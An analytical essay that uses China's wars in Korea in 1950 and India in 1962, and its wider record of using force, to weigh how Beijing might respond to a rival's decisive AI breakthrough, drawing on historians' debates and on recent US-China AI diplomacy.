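# China's use of force and strategic culture as evidence for how Beijing would respond to a rival's AI breakthrough

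## What is being predicted, and from what evidence?

Since 1950 the People's Republic of China (PRC) has fought the United States in Korea, India in the Himalayas and Vietnam along its southern border. It has also used force on a smaller scale against the Soviet Union, Taiwan and rival claimants in the South China Sea. Historians and political scientists have studied these episodes for decades, mostly to learn when Beijing fights and when it stops. More recently, people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have used the same record to try to predict what Beijing would do if it believed that the United States was about to gain, or had already gained, a decisive lead in AI.

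Here, an "AI breakthrough" means a decisive advance, one that could give the United States a large and lasting military or economic advantage. Beijing's response would depend on what Chinese leaders believe, so they could react strongly to an imaginary breakthrough and not at all to a real one they dismissed as marketing. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game at RAND, an American research institute, in which players advised an American president. The players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over the others argued for a more aggressive response. Their view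 of that advantage also determined how seriously they took options that might destabilise relations with China. The players were acting as American officials, so the game is not evidence about Chinese choices, but the same judgement probably matters at least as much in Beijing.

The question matters now because of what American companies reported in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks working with internal data at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. It estimated that as of October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of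 two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real research work than the well-known forecasts project, and that the gap is widening. A Chinese analyst with the same public material could conclude either that a breakthrough is imminent or that it is not.

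### The range of responses

Beijing's mildest option is to speed up its own programme with more money, chips, electricity and people. This threatens nobody directly, but it takes time, and China might not have much if its rival's lead is decisive. The next option is espionage, which means stealing the methods behind an American system or its weights, the trained numbers that let whoever holds them run it. Great powers spy on each other even when relations are calm, so a forecast that China would do these two things is not very informative.

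The United States and China are already negotiating over AI. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent later said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Talks have a drawback for a country that believes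 it is losing, because the country that is ahead can keep working on AI while they go on.

Economic coercion would mean withholding something that American AI companies or their suppliers need, such as processed minerals, or shutting American firms out of the Chinese market. Covert sabotage would be more aggressive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The measures they list range from covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physical attacks on data centres. If Beijing used a hidden cyberattack, it could deny responsibility, and Washington could pretend to believe the denial.

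Pressure on Taiwan is riskier still. The island is central to making advanced AI chips, so a blockade or a campaign of military exercises around it could hurt the American programme without China firing on American territory, but it could also bring in the American navy. The last step is open attack, whether a missile strike on data centres or a war against American forces in the Pacific.

The order is rough, and Beijing could take several of these steps at once, but the list helps make a forecast specific. Two people may both say that China "would respond forcefully" when one has export bans in mind and the other has missiles.

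### Two kinds of striking first

A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively when no attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to be worse later. Writers on the subject often use the two terms interchangeably. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strikes on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, American officials seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme, but they did not carry one out.

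The difference between preventive and preemptive attacks matters for AI because a training run, unlike an army massing on a border, is not a sign of an imminent attack. If Beijing attacked over an American breakthrough, it would most likely be acting preventively, out of fear of where the balance of power would stand in two or five years. But if Chinese leaders thought Washington meant to use the new system at once, for instance to find and disable China's nuclear missiles, they would see their own attack as preemptive. So evidence that China has struck when it thought an attack was coming does not show that it would strike because it expected the balance to shift against it.

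### Risk, hostility and capability

A government's willingness to take risks is distinct from its hostility toward a rival and from its strength. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, describes cases that show the difference. In 1958 China was bitterly hostile to the United States and was shelling Jinmen, an island just off its coast that Taiwan's forces held. When American warships escorted the supply convoys, Chinese gunners fired on the Taiwanese ships but not the American ones.

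China has not always been more willing to use force when it was stronger. In 1950 it sent a much worse-armed army to fight the United States, the most powerful state in the world. Its navy improved greatly between 1988 and 2012, but by Godwin and Miller's account, Beijing never used its armed forces in that period to expel another country from a disputed islet in the South China Sea. It pressed its claims with civilian patrol ships instead. Godwin and Miller warn that China's reluctance to confront the American military may fade as its own forces improve, so capability is still relevant. But a forecaster needs to know how large a chance of war with a nuclear-armed United States Chinese leaders would accept to avoid falling behind, and a new missile or an angry editorial is weak evidence of that.

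### Who decides

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party. The party is led by its Politburo, which has around two dozen members. Seven of them form the Standing Committee, which ranks above the rest and which Outlook India's *China's Politburo Explained* describes as the country's highest decision-making body. A separate party body, the Central Military Commission, commands the PLA. The person with the last word, whatever offices he holds, is informally called the "paramount leader". Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping were paramount leaders, and Xi, the current one, is both general secretary of the party and chairman of the commission.

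The number of people with a real say in China's decisions to use force has varied. Godwin and Miller, drawing on the Chinese scholars Wang and Xu, write that Mao, his premier Zhou Enlai and a few colleagues could settle both strategy and tactics with little or no opposition. By 2013 ministries, PLA departments, think tanks, state companies and a loud nationalist public online were all trying to influence decisions. Fewer military leaders have a say now. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. On January 24, 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, this left only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, whose job includes investigating other officers. In October the party promoted him to the Politburo,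 as NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports, and ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes that it announced nobody for the commission's vacant seats. For now, any discussion of war inside the commission is therefore between Xi and Zhang Shengmin.

Outsiders see almost none of this. Godwin and Miller call the Standing Committee "always opaque" and say that nobody outside can measure the PLA's influence in a crisis or know what the commission is considering. *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, a UA.News report relaying the South China Morning Post, says journalists at the October meeting worked out the probable new heads of several regional commands from the insignia on generals' uniforms. Beijing had not announced the appointments. Foreigners who have to rely on uniforms to learn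 who probably commands the forces facing the South China Sea are unlikely to learn in time what Xi has concluded about an American AI model. Historians can follow the debates of 1950 fairly closely, but only because Chinese documents and memoirs appeared decades later. For now, forecasters have to argue from China's past conduct.

### The main uses of force since 1950

Godwin and Miller's survey, which ends in 2012, covers every case in this table except the last.

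| Date | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1953 | United States and its UN coalition, in Korea | Armistice; North Korea survived |
| 1954–1955 | Taiwan | China took some offshore islands; the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan |
| 1958 | Taiwan | China's artillery blockade of Jinmen failed |
| 1962 | India | China declared a ceasefire and returned to its pre-war positions |
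| 1965–1973 | United States, in North Vietnam | No American ground invasion of the North |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | Both sides agreed to reopen border talks |
| 1974 | South Vietnam | China took the rest of the Paracel Islands |
| 1979 | Vietnam | China withdrew; Vietnam stayed in Cambodia until 1989 |
| 1988 | Vietnam | China sank Vietnamese vessels and kept Johnson Reef |
| 1995–1996 | Taiwan | Missile tests and exercises; the United States sent two carrier groups; no fighting |
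| 2020 | India | Deaths on both sides in the Galwan Valley; both armies later pulled back from the site |

The base rate depends heavily on the forecaster's reference class, meaning the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to count. Counting only China's large wars gives three in about three-quarters of a century, and none since 1979. Counting every row gives eleven. In four of those (Korea, Vietnam in the 1960s, the Soviet border and Galwan), the opponent itself had nuclear weapons, as it would in an AI crisis with the United States. The stakes in the eleven cases were territory, a communist ally next door, China's standing against the Soviet Union, or Taiwan, and never a technology.

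The table also leaves out cases in which Beijing threatened force but did not use it. Godwin and Miller identify one in 1991, when politicians in Taipei debated narrowing the territory over which their government claimed sovereignty. Anyone who looks only at the wars will therefore overestimate how often Beijing follows a threat with force.

### What each kind of evidence could show

China's wars are the best-documented evidence, especially those of 1950, 1962 and 1979. They can show what sort of danger has led Chinese leaders to fight, how much warning those leaders gave and what made them stop. But all three were land wars on or near China's borders, so they are much less informative about a threat with no location, such as a rival's AI breakthrough.

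Military doctrine comes from what the PLA writes for its own officers. It can show how China would fight once its leaders had decided to, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would decide to. Godwin and Miller's account of China's 1979 attack on Vietnam shows the difference. Surprise has been part of PLA doctrine since the 1930s, and the time and place of the attack did surprise Vietnam, but Beijing had already made clear in public that an attack was coming.

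The broadest arguments rely on strategic culture, meaning the lasting beliefs a country's elite shares about war, enemies and the usefulness of force. If such beliefs exist and steer decisions, they should affect Beijing's response to a rival's AI breakthrough as well as its conduct in Himalayan border conflicts, since the same kind of people would be deciding. This makes culture attractive to forecasters, but its influence is very hard to test because a writer can usually find a tradition to fit whatever Beijing did.

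Earlier technology races are the closest in subject to an AI breakthrough. The United States has pulled ahead of China in military technology before, and China's reactions show whether it tends to copy, catch up, bargain or lash out. But those leads may have seemed less final than an AI breakthrough would. Crises with the United States since 1999 involved the right opponent and institutions closer to today's, but the stakes were far smaller, as in the bombing of an embassy and a collision between two aircraft.

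Forecasters' past record also bears on how much confidence these predictions deserve. In 1950 Beijing tried to deter American forces from crossing the 38th parallel into North Korea. They crossed it, and Washington was surprised when the Chinese army crossed the Yalu River in October.

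## Why did China enter the Korean War in 1950?

On June 25, 1950, Kim Il-sung, the communist leader of North Korea, invaded the South. Within three days, President Harry Truman decided to defend South Korea and sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which put Taiwan out of reach of the Chinese army preparing to invade it. The People's Republic was less than nine months old. *The Sino-Soviet Alliance and China's Entry into the Korean War* (Chen 1992) describes how its leaders postponed the Taiwan campaign and turned to Korea.

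### From the Seventh Fleet to Inchon

On July 2 Zhou Enlai told Stalin that if the Americans crossed the 38th parallel, Chinese soldiers disguised as Koreans would fight them. He asked for Soviet aircraft to protect these soldiers, and Stalin promised to do his best. The historian Donggil Kim reconstructs this exchange from Russian archives in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016). On July 7 Beijing decided to form a Northeast Border Defence Army, and by early August the army had more than 250,000 troops near the Korean border.

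Mao soon stopped treating an American crossing of the 38th parallel as a condition for sending troops. On July 12, with North Korea winning, he told one of its generals that 320,000 Chinese soldiers were available if Pyongyang wanted them. On August 4 he told the Politburo that an American victory would make the United States a threat to China. Gao Gang, who commanded the northeastern region, asked his officers that month whether China should wait to be attacked or destroy the enemy outside Chinese territory. Donggil Kim adds a domestic motive. The war had set off bank withdrawals and panic buying in Chinese cities, and rumours that the party would fall and its defeated rival, Chiang Kai-shek, would return. A quick North Korean victory would have helped to end the panic and the rumours.

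China nevertheless stayed out in August. Chen, writing before most of the Russian documents were open, attributed this partly to the border army not being ready and partly to Kim Il-sung wanting to win without Chinese help. But Donggil Kim later found that Kim Il-sung had asked Stalin for foreign troops, including Chinese ones, as early as July 13. Stalin did not act on the request. He was pleased to have the American army stuck in Asia, away from Europe.

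On September 15 United Nations (UN) forces, most of them American, landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and within two weeks they had retaken Seoul. Historians disagree about what Mao wanted at this point. Chen emphasises China's preparations. Beijing sent officers to survey the ground in Korea, and Zhou laid down principles for fighting there without relying on others. Donggil Kim emphasises what Chinese leaders told Soviet visitors, such as Mao's remark on September 22 that the Americans were not ready for a long, large war and might accept a compromise. Both may be right, since Mao could prepare for a war he hoped to avoid.

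### The decision in October

On October 1 Kim Il-sung, whose army was collapsing, appealed to Beijing for troops, and Stalin asked Mao to send them. The next morning Mao drafted a telegram telling Stalin that China would fight. But that afternoon most of the senior leaders at a party meeting opposed him, and he did not send the telegram. That night he gave the Soviet ambassador an oral message saying that intervention might have "extremely serious consequences" and that China should be patient.

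At one in the morning on October 3, Zhou called in the Indian ambassador, Panikkar. Beijing had no diplomatic relations with Washington, so India served as the messenger. Zhou told Panikkar that if UN forces crossed the parallel, China would send troops to defend North Korea. In the version that India passed to Britain, China would stay out if only South Korean troops crossed, but Donggil Kim found no Chinese document with that exception. American officials thought the warning was a bluff. Kim thinks Zhou was trying to stop the UN advance so that China would not have to fight. Chen and another historian, William Stueck, think Zhou was gaining time for final preparations and justifying the intervention in advance.

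The leadership met again on October 4, and the majority still opposed war. China was exhausted after decades of fighting. The party had not finished land reform or suppressed its armed opponents at home, and the PLA's weapons were far inferior to American ones. On the morning of October 5 Mao won over Peng Dehuai, the general he wanted as commander, and Peng argued for intervention that afternoon. A telegram from Stalin probably arrived during the meeting. Stalin wrote that the United States was not ready for a big war. If war was unavoidable, he added, it should come now rather than in several years, when Japan would have recovered as an American ally. The Politburo agreed to send troops, provided the Soviet Union supplied weapons and air cover.

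Zhou went to Stalin's house on the Black Sea to settle the terms. On October 11 Stalin told him that the Soviet air force could not support Chinese troops for at least two months, and they jointly advised Mao to keep his army out. Mao agreed the next day and ordered his commanders to halt. Stalin then told Kim Il-sung to evacuate Korea.

On October 13 the Politburo reversed the decision again. Peng argued that Chinese troops could occupy the mountains north of a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, the narrow part of the peninsula, and that the Americans would stop when they learned of it, giving China six months to train and equip its army. He had reason to expect the Americans to stop. Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, had ordered his non-Korean troops to stay south of a line near there, and Britain had sent assurances through India that only Koreans would go near the Chinese frontier.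 Donggil Kim concludes that these measures, which were meant to keep China out of the war, helped persuade it to enter by making intervention look low-risk.

MacArthur lifted the limit on October 17. That same day Mao told his troops to wait until he had heard Zhou's account of the talks with Stalin. Mao ordered them across the Yalu River on October 18, and they began crossing the following evening. Peng learned that day that MacArthur had lifted the limit, and he went ahead.

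### The first attack, the pause and the November offensive

On October 21 Mao changed the defensive plan and told Peng to attack South Korean divisions first. The fighting began on October 25. In the first days of November Chinese troops inflicted heavy losses on an American cavalry regiment at Unsan, but soon afterwards they withdrew into the mountains.

The two sides then had little contact for more than two weeks. The pause was militarily useful to Peng, whose troops were short of food and ammunition, and in his memoirs he described the withdrawal as a way to lure the enemy north. The pause can also look like a last warning to Washington to stop short of the border. Peng may have welcomed an American halt, but he was preparing an ambush. On November 24 MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war. The Chinese attacked in force the next night, and within about a month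 they had driven the UN armies out of North Korea.

### Border security or revolution?

Allen Whiting gave the classic account in 1960, working from Western intelligence, Chinese newspapers and Beijing's radio broadcasts. He argued that a reluctant Beijing began the necessary military preparations only after the Inchon landing, tried to deter the Americans from coming north, and fought to defend its border when deterrence failed. Until the 1980s nearly all Western scholars agreed that China would have stayed out if UN forces had stopped at the 38th parallel. Godwin and Miller still give much the same explanation, that Beijing wanted to preserve a communist neighbour and keep American forces off its border.

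Whiting was wrong about the timing. Beijing was assembling its border army ten weeks before the Inchon landing, and Mao was offering troops while the Americans were losing. But his account fits October better, when Chinese leaders repeatedly discussed what would happen if American forces reached the Yalu.

Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, explains China's entry mainly by ideology. He argues that Mao felt a duty to revolution in Asia and the world and wanted to keep up the momentum of the revolution at home. These motives explain China's early offers of troops better than border defence alone does. Chen also points out that Mao went ahead after Stalin had refused prompt air cover, which a more cautious leader might have used as an excuse to stay out.

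Donggil Kim objects that Mao backed out twice, on October 2 and October 12, when the military odds looked bad, and that he repeatedly put practical interests ahead of ideology. The refusal on October 2 is weak evidence about Mao himself, because he had wanted to fight that morning and his colleagues stopped him. The October 12 decision is harder for Chen to explain, because Mao immediately accepted the advice to stay out, even though it meant abandoning North Korea. He probably did want to help the revolution in Korea, but not regardless of the risk.

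### A worse war later, or the alliance with Stalin?

Thomas Christensen's *Windows and War* applies a theory of how Chinese leaders judged trends to Korea and other wars. Christensen argues that Mao feared a worse war later, fought from a weaker position, if he let the Americans settle along the Yalu. The best evidence is Mao's October 13 telegram to Zhou, quoted by Chen. Mao wrote that if the enemy reached the river, it would tie down the whole border army in the northeast and control the electric power supply of southern Manchuria, China's industrial centre. Even without an invasion, China would have had to guard a long frontier indefinitely when it wanted to rebuild its economy.

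This argument explains why Mao could believe British assurances about American intentions in 1950 and still want to fight. But it doesn't fully explain his thinking that summer, when American troops held only the southeastern corner of Korea and he may simply have seen a chance to win easily.

Shen Zhihua, a Chinese historian who has worked extensively in Russian archives, stresses the alliance with Moscow. He argues that Mao sent troops without air cover because he wanted Soviet security guarantees and economic aid in the years ahead. A review of his book from the USC US-China Institute notes that he puts China's security first, whereas Chen emphasizes revolution. Shen sees the alliance as a weak state's way to obtain that security. Mao's gamble on Stalin soon succeeded. In *China and the dispatch of the Soviet Air Force*, Shen (2010) found that Stalin approved air cover twelve days after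 the Chinese army entered the war.

Soviet pressure certainly mattered on October 5, but it explains the final reversal less well. By October 12, Stalin had accepted that China would stay out and was arranging North Korea's evacuation, though Mao may still have wanted to impress him.

Donggil Kim argues that the Politburo expected to secure northern Korea without a fight. This helps explain why the lack of Soviet aircraft no longer seemed decisive, but it goes too far, because Mao also wrote in his October 13 telegram of destroying several South Korean divisions in the first stage of the war. He seems to have hoped to avoid the Americans for some months while defeating the weaker South Koreans.

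The most convincing account of the October decision therefore combines Whiting's and Christensen's explanations. The ideology Chen emphasizes helps explain why Mao was keener to intervene than his colleagues, and the alliance politics Shen describes explains why Mao thought China would not have to fight alone for long.

### The documents that changed the debate

Much of the argument depends on what Mao told Stalin on October 2. Beijing published a draft telegram in which Mao promised troops, and Chen and other historians believed he had sent it. The draft suggested that Mao had already decided to intervene. In the mid-1990s, scholars obtained the Russian record of his oral message, in which he declined to send troops. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* reported it as the first sign that Mao had hesitated. The Wilson Center, an American institute that publishes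 Cold War archives, then printed a Chinese response to the discrepancy.

Shen accepts that Mao sent the oral message but reads it as deliberately ambiguous, meant to gain time to persuade colleagues and bargain with Stalin. Stalin understood it as a refusal, and on October 3 Mao also told a North Korean envoy that China would help in every way except by sending troops. So if Mao was bargaining, he was hiding it from both Stalin and the North Koreans.

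The published Chinese record still has gaps. An official chronology of Mao's life published in 2013 omits his October 12 agreement to stay out of the war, which Donggil Kim found in Russian files. A historian who relied only on what Beijing has published would conclude that Mao wavered much less than he did.

### Was it preventive or preemptive?

Chinese leaders feared an American attack on China, but little of what they said in October suggests that they thought one was about to begin, so the intervention was not preemptive in the strict sense. Peng was warning about China's later position, when American forces on the Yalu could find an excuse to attack "at any time".

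Mao's reasoning was therefore mostly preventive, but China joined a war already under way next door, as an enemy army approached and an ally asked for help. Its first plan was to hold ground, and Donggil Kim stresses that the leadership had no plan for a preemptive attack when it decided to cross the river. Calling Korea a Chinese preventive war without these qualifications makes it sound like evidence that Beijing will attack a distant rival merely for growing stronger.

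### The risk and the cost

Mao knew that the war could spread to China. In his October 2 draft he wrote that the United States might declare war, bomb Chinese cities and industrial bases, or attack the coast with its navy. The United States had atomic bombs, which China lacked, as well as a far larger economy and control of the sea and, at first, the air. Mao thought an American declaration of war would matter much less if China won in Korea, and he feared a stalemate or defeat that brought the war to China.

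To limit the danger, Mao called his soldiers the Chinese People's Volunteers, so that China and the United States were not formally at war, and planned to attack South Korean units first. China also had a defence treaty with the Soviet Union, and although Stalin would not yet send aircraft over Korea, he agreed to protect Chinese territory. Chen counts thirteen Soviet air divisions that went to China between October and December. Mao accepted a real chance that the United States would bomb China, perhaps with nuclear weapons, but he did not think bombing was certain.

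China officially counts 197,653 dead in the war, including Mao's eldest son, whom an American air raid killed in November 1950. Many estimates from outside China are around 400,000. A chapter in *In from the Cold*, a collection on the Korean War, puts Chinese casualties, a broader measure than deaths, at more than one million. Mao cannot have known these numbers in advance, but he kept fighting as they mounted, so it would be a mistake to assume that heavy losses alone would have made his government stop.

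### What a forecaster could have used

The 38th parallel, and later the Yalu, were clear boundaries, and anyone could see when an army crossed them. Beijing could warn against a crossing, and Washington could avoid a clash by holding back. A crossing was a good sign that the danger had risen, but it did not reliably predict whether Mao would act. He had been willing to fight in July, before UN forces crossed the parallel, and on October 12, after they had crossed it, he was willing to stay out.

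Zhou's warning to Panikkar was also better evidence of how much Chinese leaders cared about North Korea than of what they had agreed to do. If Donggil Kim is right about October 2, Zhou threatened war only hours after Mao had told Stalin that China would not fight. Washington was wrong to dismiss the threat, but Beijing had not decided to carry it out.

China's troop buildup on the border was hard to fake. Because Beijing had started assembling the troops in July, they could cross into Korea within six days of the final decision. Without that army in place, China could not have entered the war in time to save North Korea, whatever its leaders decided in October.

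Scobell (2003), in *China's Use of Military Force*, argues that Chinese soldiers have usually been more reluctant to fight than civilian leaders. Peng fit this pattern on the morning of October 5, when Mao had to persuade him, but eight days later he gave the Politburo a plan it could agree on. A spy who reported all the leadership's discussions up to the night of October 12 would have told Washington that China was staying out, yet the first Chinese troops crossed in force a week later.

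## Why did China attack India in 1962 and then withdraw?

India passed Zhou Enlai's warning to the West in 1950, and for most of the decade its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, tried to make China a partner. In October 1962 the Chinese army attacked India across the Himalayas. It won within a month and then withdrew to roughly where it had started.

### The border and the revolt in Tibet

China and India disputed two main areas. The western one was Aksai Chin, a high and almost empty plateau between Tibet and Xinjiang, where China had built a road to supply its army in Tibet. In the east, India regarded the McMahon Line as the border. The line runs through the high Himalayas and dates from a 1914 conference at Simla, in British India. China rejected it at the time, and Chinese maps put the border much further south, at the foot of the mountains.

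Each country already held the disputed area it needed more. In New Delhi in April 1960, Zhou hinted that China would drop its claim in the east if India dropped its claim in the west. Nehru refused because he thought the border was already legally settled, and he wanted China to leave Aksai Chin before any negotiation. He had told parliament in 1959 that what mattered was "the nation's dignity and self-respect", not two miles of territory (quoted in Neville Maxwell, *India's China War*, 1970).

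In March 1959 Tibetans in Lhasa rose against Chinese rule. The PLA crushed the revolt, and the Dalai Lama, Tibet's religious and political leader, fled to India, where Nehru gave him asylum. Mao decided that India was responsible for the revolt and wanted Tibet for itself. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told him that the revolt was the Chinese party's own fault, Mao answered, "No, this is Nehru's fault." *China's Decision for War with India in 1962*, by John Garver, quotes the exchange from a Soviet record. Both armies moved up to the border in 1959, and their patrols fought in August and October. But Mao had his troops pull back 20 kilometres and stop patrolling near the border, which then stayed fairly quiet for about two years.

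### The Forward Policy

China continued to advance in some areas. By late 1961, Indian intelligence was reporting as many as 21 new Chinese posts in the west, which gave China control of another 4,600 square kilometres (Fravel 2008, *Power Shifts and Escalation*). That November, Nehru began the Forward Policy, ordering his army to set up posts as far forward as it could, some of them behind Chinese positions. The troops went in small, lightly armed groups (Jensen 2012, *A Game of Chess and a Battle of Wits*). By the end of summer 1962, they had built 36 posts in the west, occupying 3,000 square kilometres, and 34 in the east.

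Indian leaders assumed that China would not use force against the posts. Chinese soldiers at first withdrew when they came upon one, and this encouraged New Delhi to build more. Mao then ordered his troops to stand their ground and surround the Indian posts with Chinese ones, but not to shoot. He called this "armed coexistence" and said that each side could wave its guns and practise its courage. Only he could authorise the first shot. Under rules issued that July, Chinese soldiers were to warn approaching Indians repeatedly and prepare to defend themselves only if the Indians came within 50 metres. The two sides still exchanged fire in May and again in July.

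Beijing's warnings sharpened over the same months. In May it said it would "not stand idly by" if India kept entering one disputed area. In July the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, hinted that Chinese troops might cross the McMahon Line. In early September Beijing warned that if India played with fire, the fire would consume it.

On September 8 Chinese soldiers came down from Thagla Ridge, at the eastern end of the border, and surrounded the Indian post at Dhola. Garver puts their number at 800. Fravel says they were a company, normally a much smaller unit, and that Indian reports deliberately exaggerated their number. Dhola was north of the McMahon Line, but India held that the border followed the ridge. The Indian government ordered its army to drive the Chinese off.

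### The assurance from Washington

Beijing was also worried about an attack from Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek began mobilising his forces in early 1962 to invade the mainland. Zhou feared that a war with India could merge with a Nationalist attack and bring in the United States. He sent Wang Bingnan, the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, back to his post to find out what Washington intended. On June 23 the American ambassador there, John Cabot, told Wang that the United States did not intend to support an attack from Taiwan. By Wang's account, the promise applied only "under present circumstances", but he later learned that it had played a "very big role" in Beijing's decisions.

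### Two offensives and a withdrawal

Mao gave up on armed coexistence in early October. He told Zhou and Lin Biao, the defence minister, that Nehru wanted to use force. On October 6 India rejected another Chinese proposal for talks, and Mao and the Central Military Commission decided in principle on a large attack. Indian troops then tried to outflank Thagla Ridge, and eleven Chinese soldiers died in the fighting on October 10. Two days later Nehru told reporters that his army still had orders to clear Chinese troops from the country. The Politburo approved the war plan on October 18.

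Chinese artillery opened fire on a weak Indian garrison in the Namka Chu valley at five in the morning on October 20, as Mastro describes. The town of Tawang fell three days later, and the fighting in the west ended on October 27. Zhou proposed talks on October 24, and there was a lull of about three weeks.

In *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence* (1975), Allen Whiting interpreted the lull as a chance for India to abandon the Forward Policy. Garver thinks Whiting was probably right but found nothing in the Chinese sources that confirms it. Garver also found no sign of a separate decision to resume the war, so the leadership had probably approved both stages in October. The Chinese army may have paused both to let India reconsider and to bring up supplies, and it is hard to tell these motives apart from the pause alone.

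Nehru did not accept Zhou's offer, and on November 14 Indian troops attacked again in the east. Four days later China launched the offensive it had prepared. Indian defences collapsed, and Chinese soldiers reached the last foothills above the Brahmaputra valley. On November 21 Beijing announced a ceasefire and said its troops would withdraw. China gave up the territory it had taken south of the McMahon Line but kept Aksai Chin.

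India's defence ministry later counted 1,383 soldiers killed, 1,696 missing and 3,968 captured. China's official figure for its own dead is 722.

### How to teach a lesson

Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, treats 1962 as a punitive war, in which China hits an opponent hard to change its behaviour and then leaves. He puts the 1969 clashes with the Soviet Union and the 1979 invasion of Vietnam in the same group.

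Xu Yan, a Chinese military historian whom Garver cites, says China's leaders had concluded that small blows were useless, because Indian troops driven from one place would advance in another. Liu Bocheng, the marshal in charge of strategy, wanted to concentrate superior numbers in one area and win quickly. Aksai Chin was the most important land in dispute, but China put its main effort in the east, where supply was easier and India could bring up more troops. Beating a few thin garrisons in the west would not have hurt India enough, so the plan depended on having a sizeable Indian force to destroy.

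The planners decided on the halt before the war began. The commission's staff proposed that Chinese forces stop fighting and withdraw as soon as they had met their military goals, citing "practical difficulties" at home. The withdrawal also fitted Mao's aim of getting Nehru to negotiate, which would have been harder with a Chinese army still in the foothills.

Beijing had threatened India in public for months before the October offensive and had already surrounded an Indian post. The scale of the offensive did surprise New Delhi, so Stevens is partly right to call it a surprise attack.

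### What the lesson achieved and what it cost

India stopped using its army to push into land that China held, and China kept the road through Aksai Chin. Mao had also hoped for a lasting peace. According to one account, he told his generals that an impressive victory would guarantee at least thirty years of peace with India, and according to a Chinese diplomat, he expected ten years of stability on the border. But in September 1967 the two armies fought at Nathu La, a mountain pass, and 32 Chinese and 65 Indian soldiers died. The first formal talks on settling the border began only in 1981.

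China got what it wanted on the ground fairly easily, but the war left it with a stronger and more hostile neighbour. The Indian Army nearly doubled in size after the defeat, and ten of its new divisions were trained for the mountains. India also moved closer to the Soviet Union, which became China's main enemy later in the 1960s. Garver considers fear of China a major reason why India kept open the option of building nuclear weapons, which it openly acquired in 1998. Pardesi (2012) argues in *The Legacy of 1962 and China's India Policy* that Tibet, the militarised border and Chinese fears of containment still troubled relations half a century later. In 2020, soldiers died in the Galwan valley, where Chinese troops had surrounded an Indian post in 1962.

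### Provocation, misreading or weakness?

Maxwell, as Whiting summarises him, sees India's Forward Policy as the main cause of the war and says Nehru had put the two countries on a "collision course" by refusing to bargain. Maxwell also points out that Nehru took this position about a year before the Indian public knew of the dispute, so he can't have been giving in to public opinion at the time. Zhou's proposed swap would have let both countries keep what they already held, and Garver thinks Nehru could probably have persuaded Indians to accept it. But China had also been moving its posts forward, and the Indian government saw the Forward Policy as a response.

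Whiting accepts much of this but doesn't think the Forward Policy fully explains the war. A few isolated posts at the end of long supply lines were no strategic threat to China, and Beijing had spent years trying to reach a deal. He also looks to China's other troubles at the time, including Tibet, and reads the months before the attack as a failure of deterrence. China backed its verbal warnings with moves on the ground, but India did not believe them. Beijing was partly responsible, because its soldiers had at first retreated.

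Garver tests both men's accounts against Chinese books and memoirs published from the 1990s. He finds that Chinese leaders were right about the border, where India was taking land that China claimed and in places already controlled. But they were wrong about Tibet, where Mao blamed Nehru for a rebellion that China's own policies had largely caused. Nehru wanted Tibet to have autonomy under Chinese rule. India had helped to block a Tibetan appeal to the United Nations in 1950, formally recognised Tibet as Chinese in 1954, and discouraged further appeals after the revolt. However, American intelligence supplied Tibetan rebels from 1957, and Garver guesses that Nehru knew roughly what was happening and ignored it, perhaps to put pressure on Beijing.

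The mistaken belief that India wanted to control Tibet was still influencing Chinese decisions in October 1962. Four days before the attack, General Lei Yingfu gave Mao a list of India's motives with control of Tibet at the top, and Mao agreed. But Mao had believed this since 1959, when he responded to the border clashes by pulling his troops back, so the belief can't explain why he went to war three years later. Scroll.in quotes Bruce Riedel, an American specialist on South Asia, as saying that Mao had probably decided by 1959 to take "firm action" against Nehru. If so, he hadn't yet settled on war. The belief more likely affected how hard China struck, because it led Mao to see scattered Indian posts as part of a plan to break up China.

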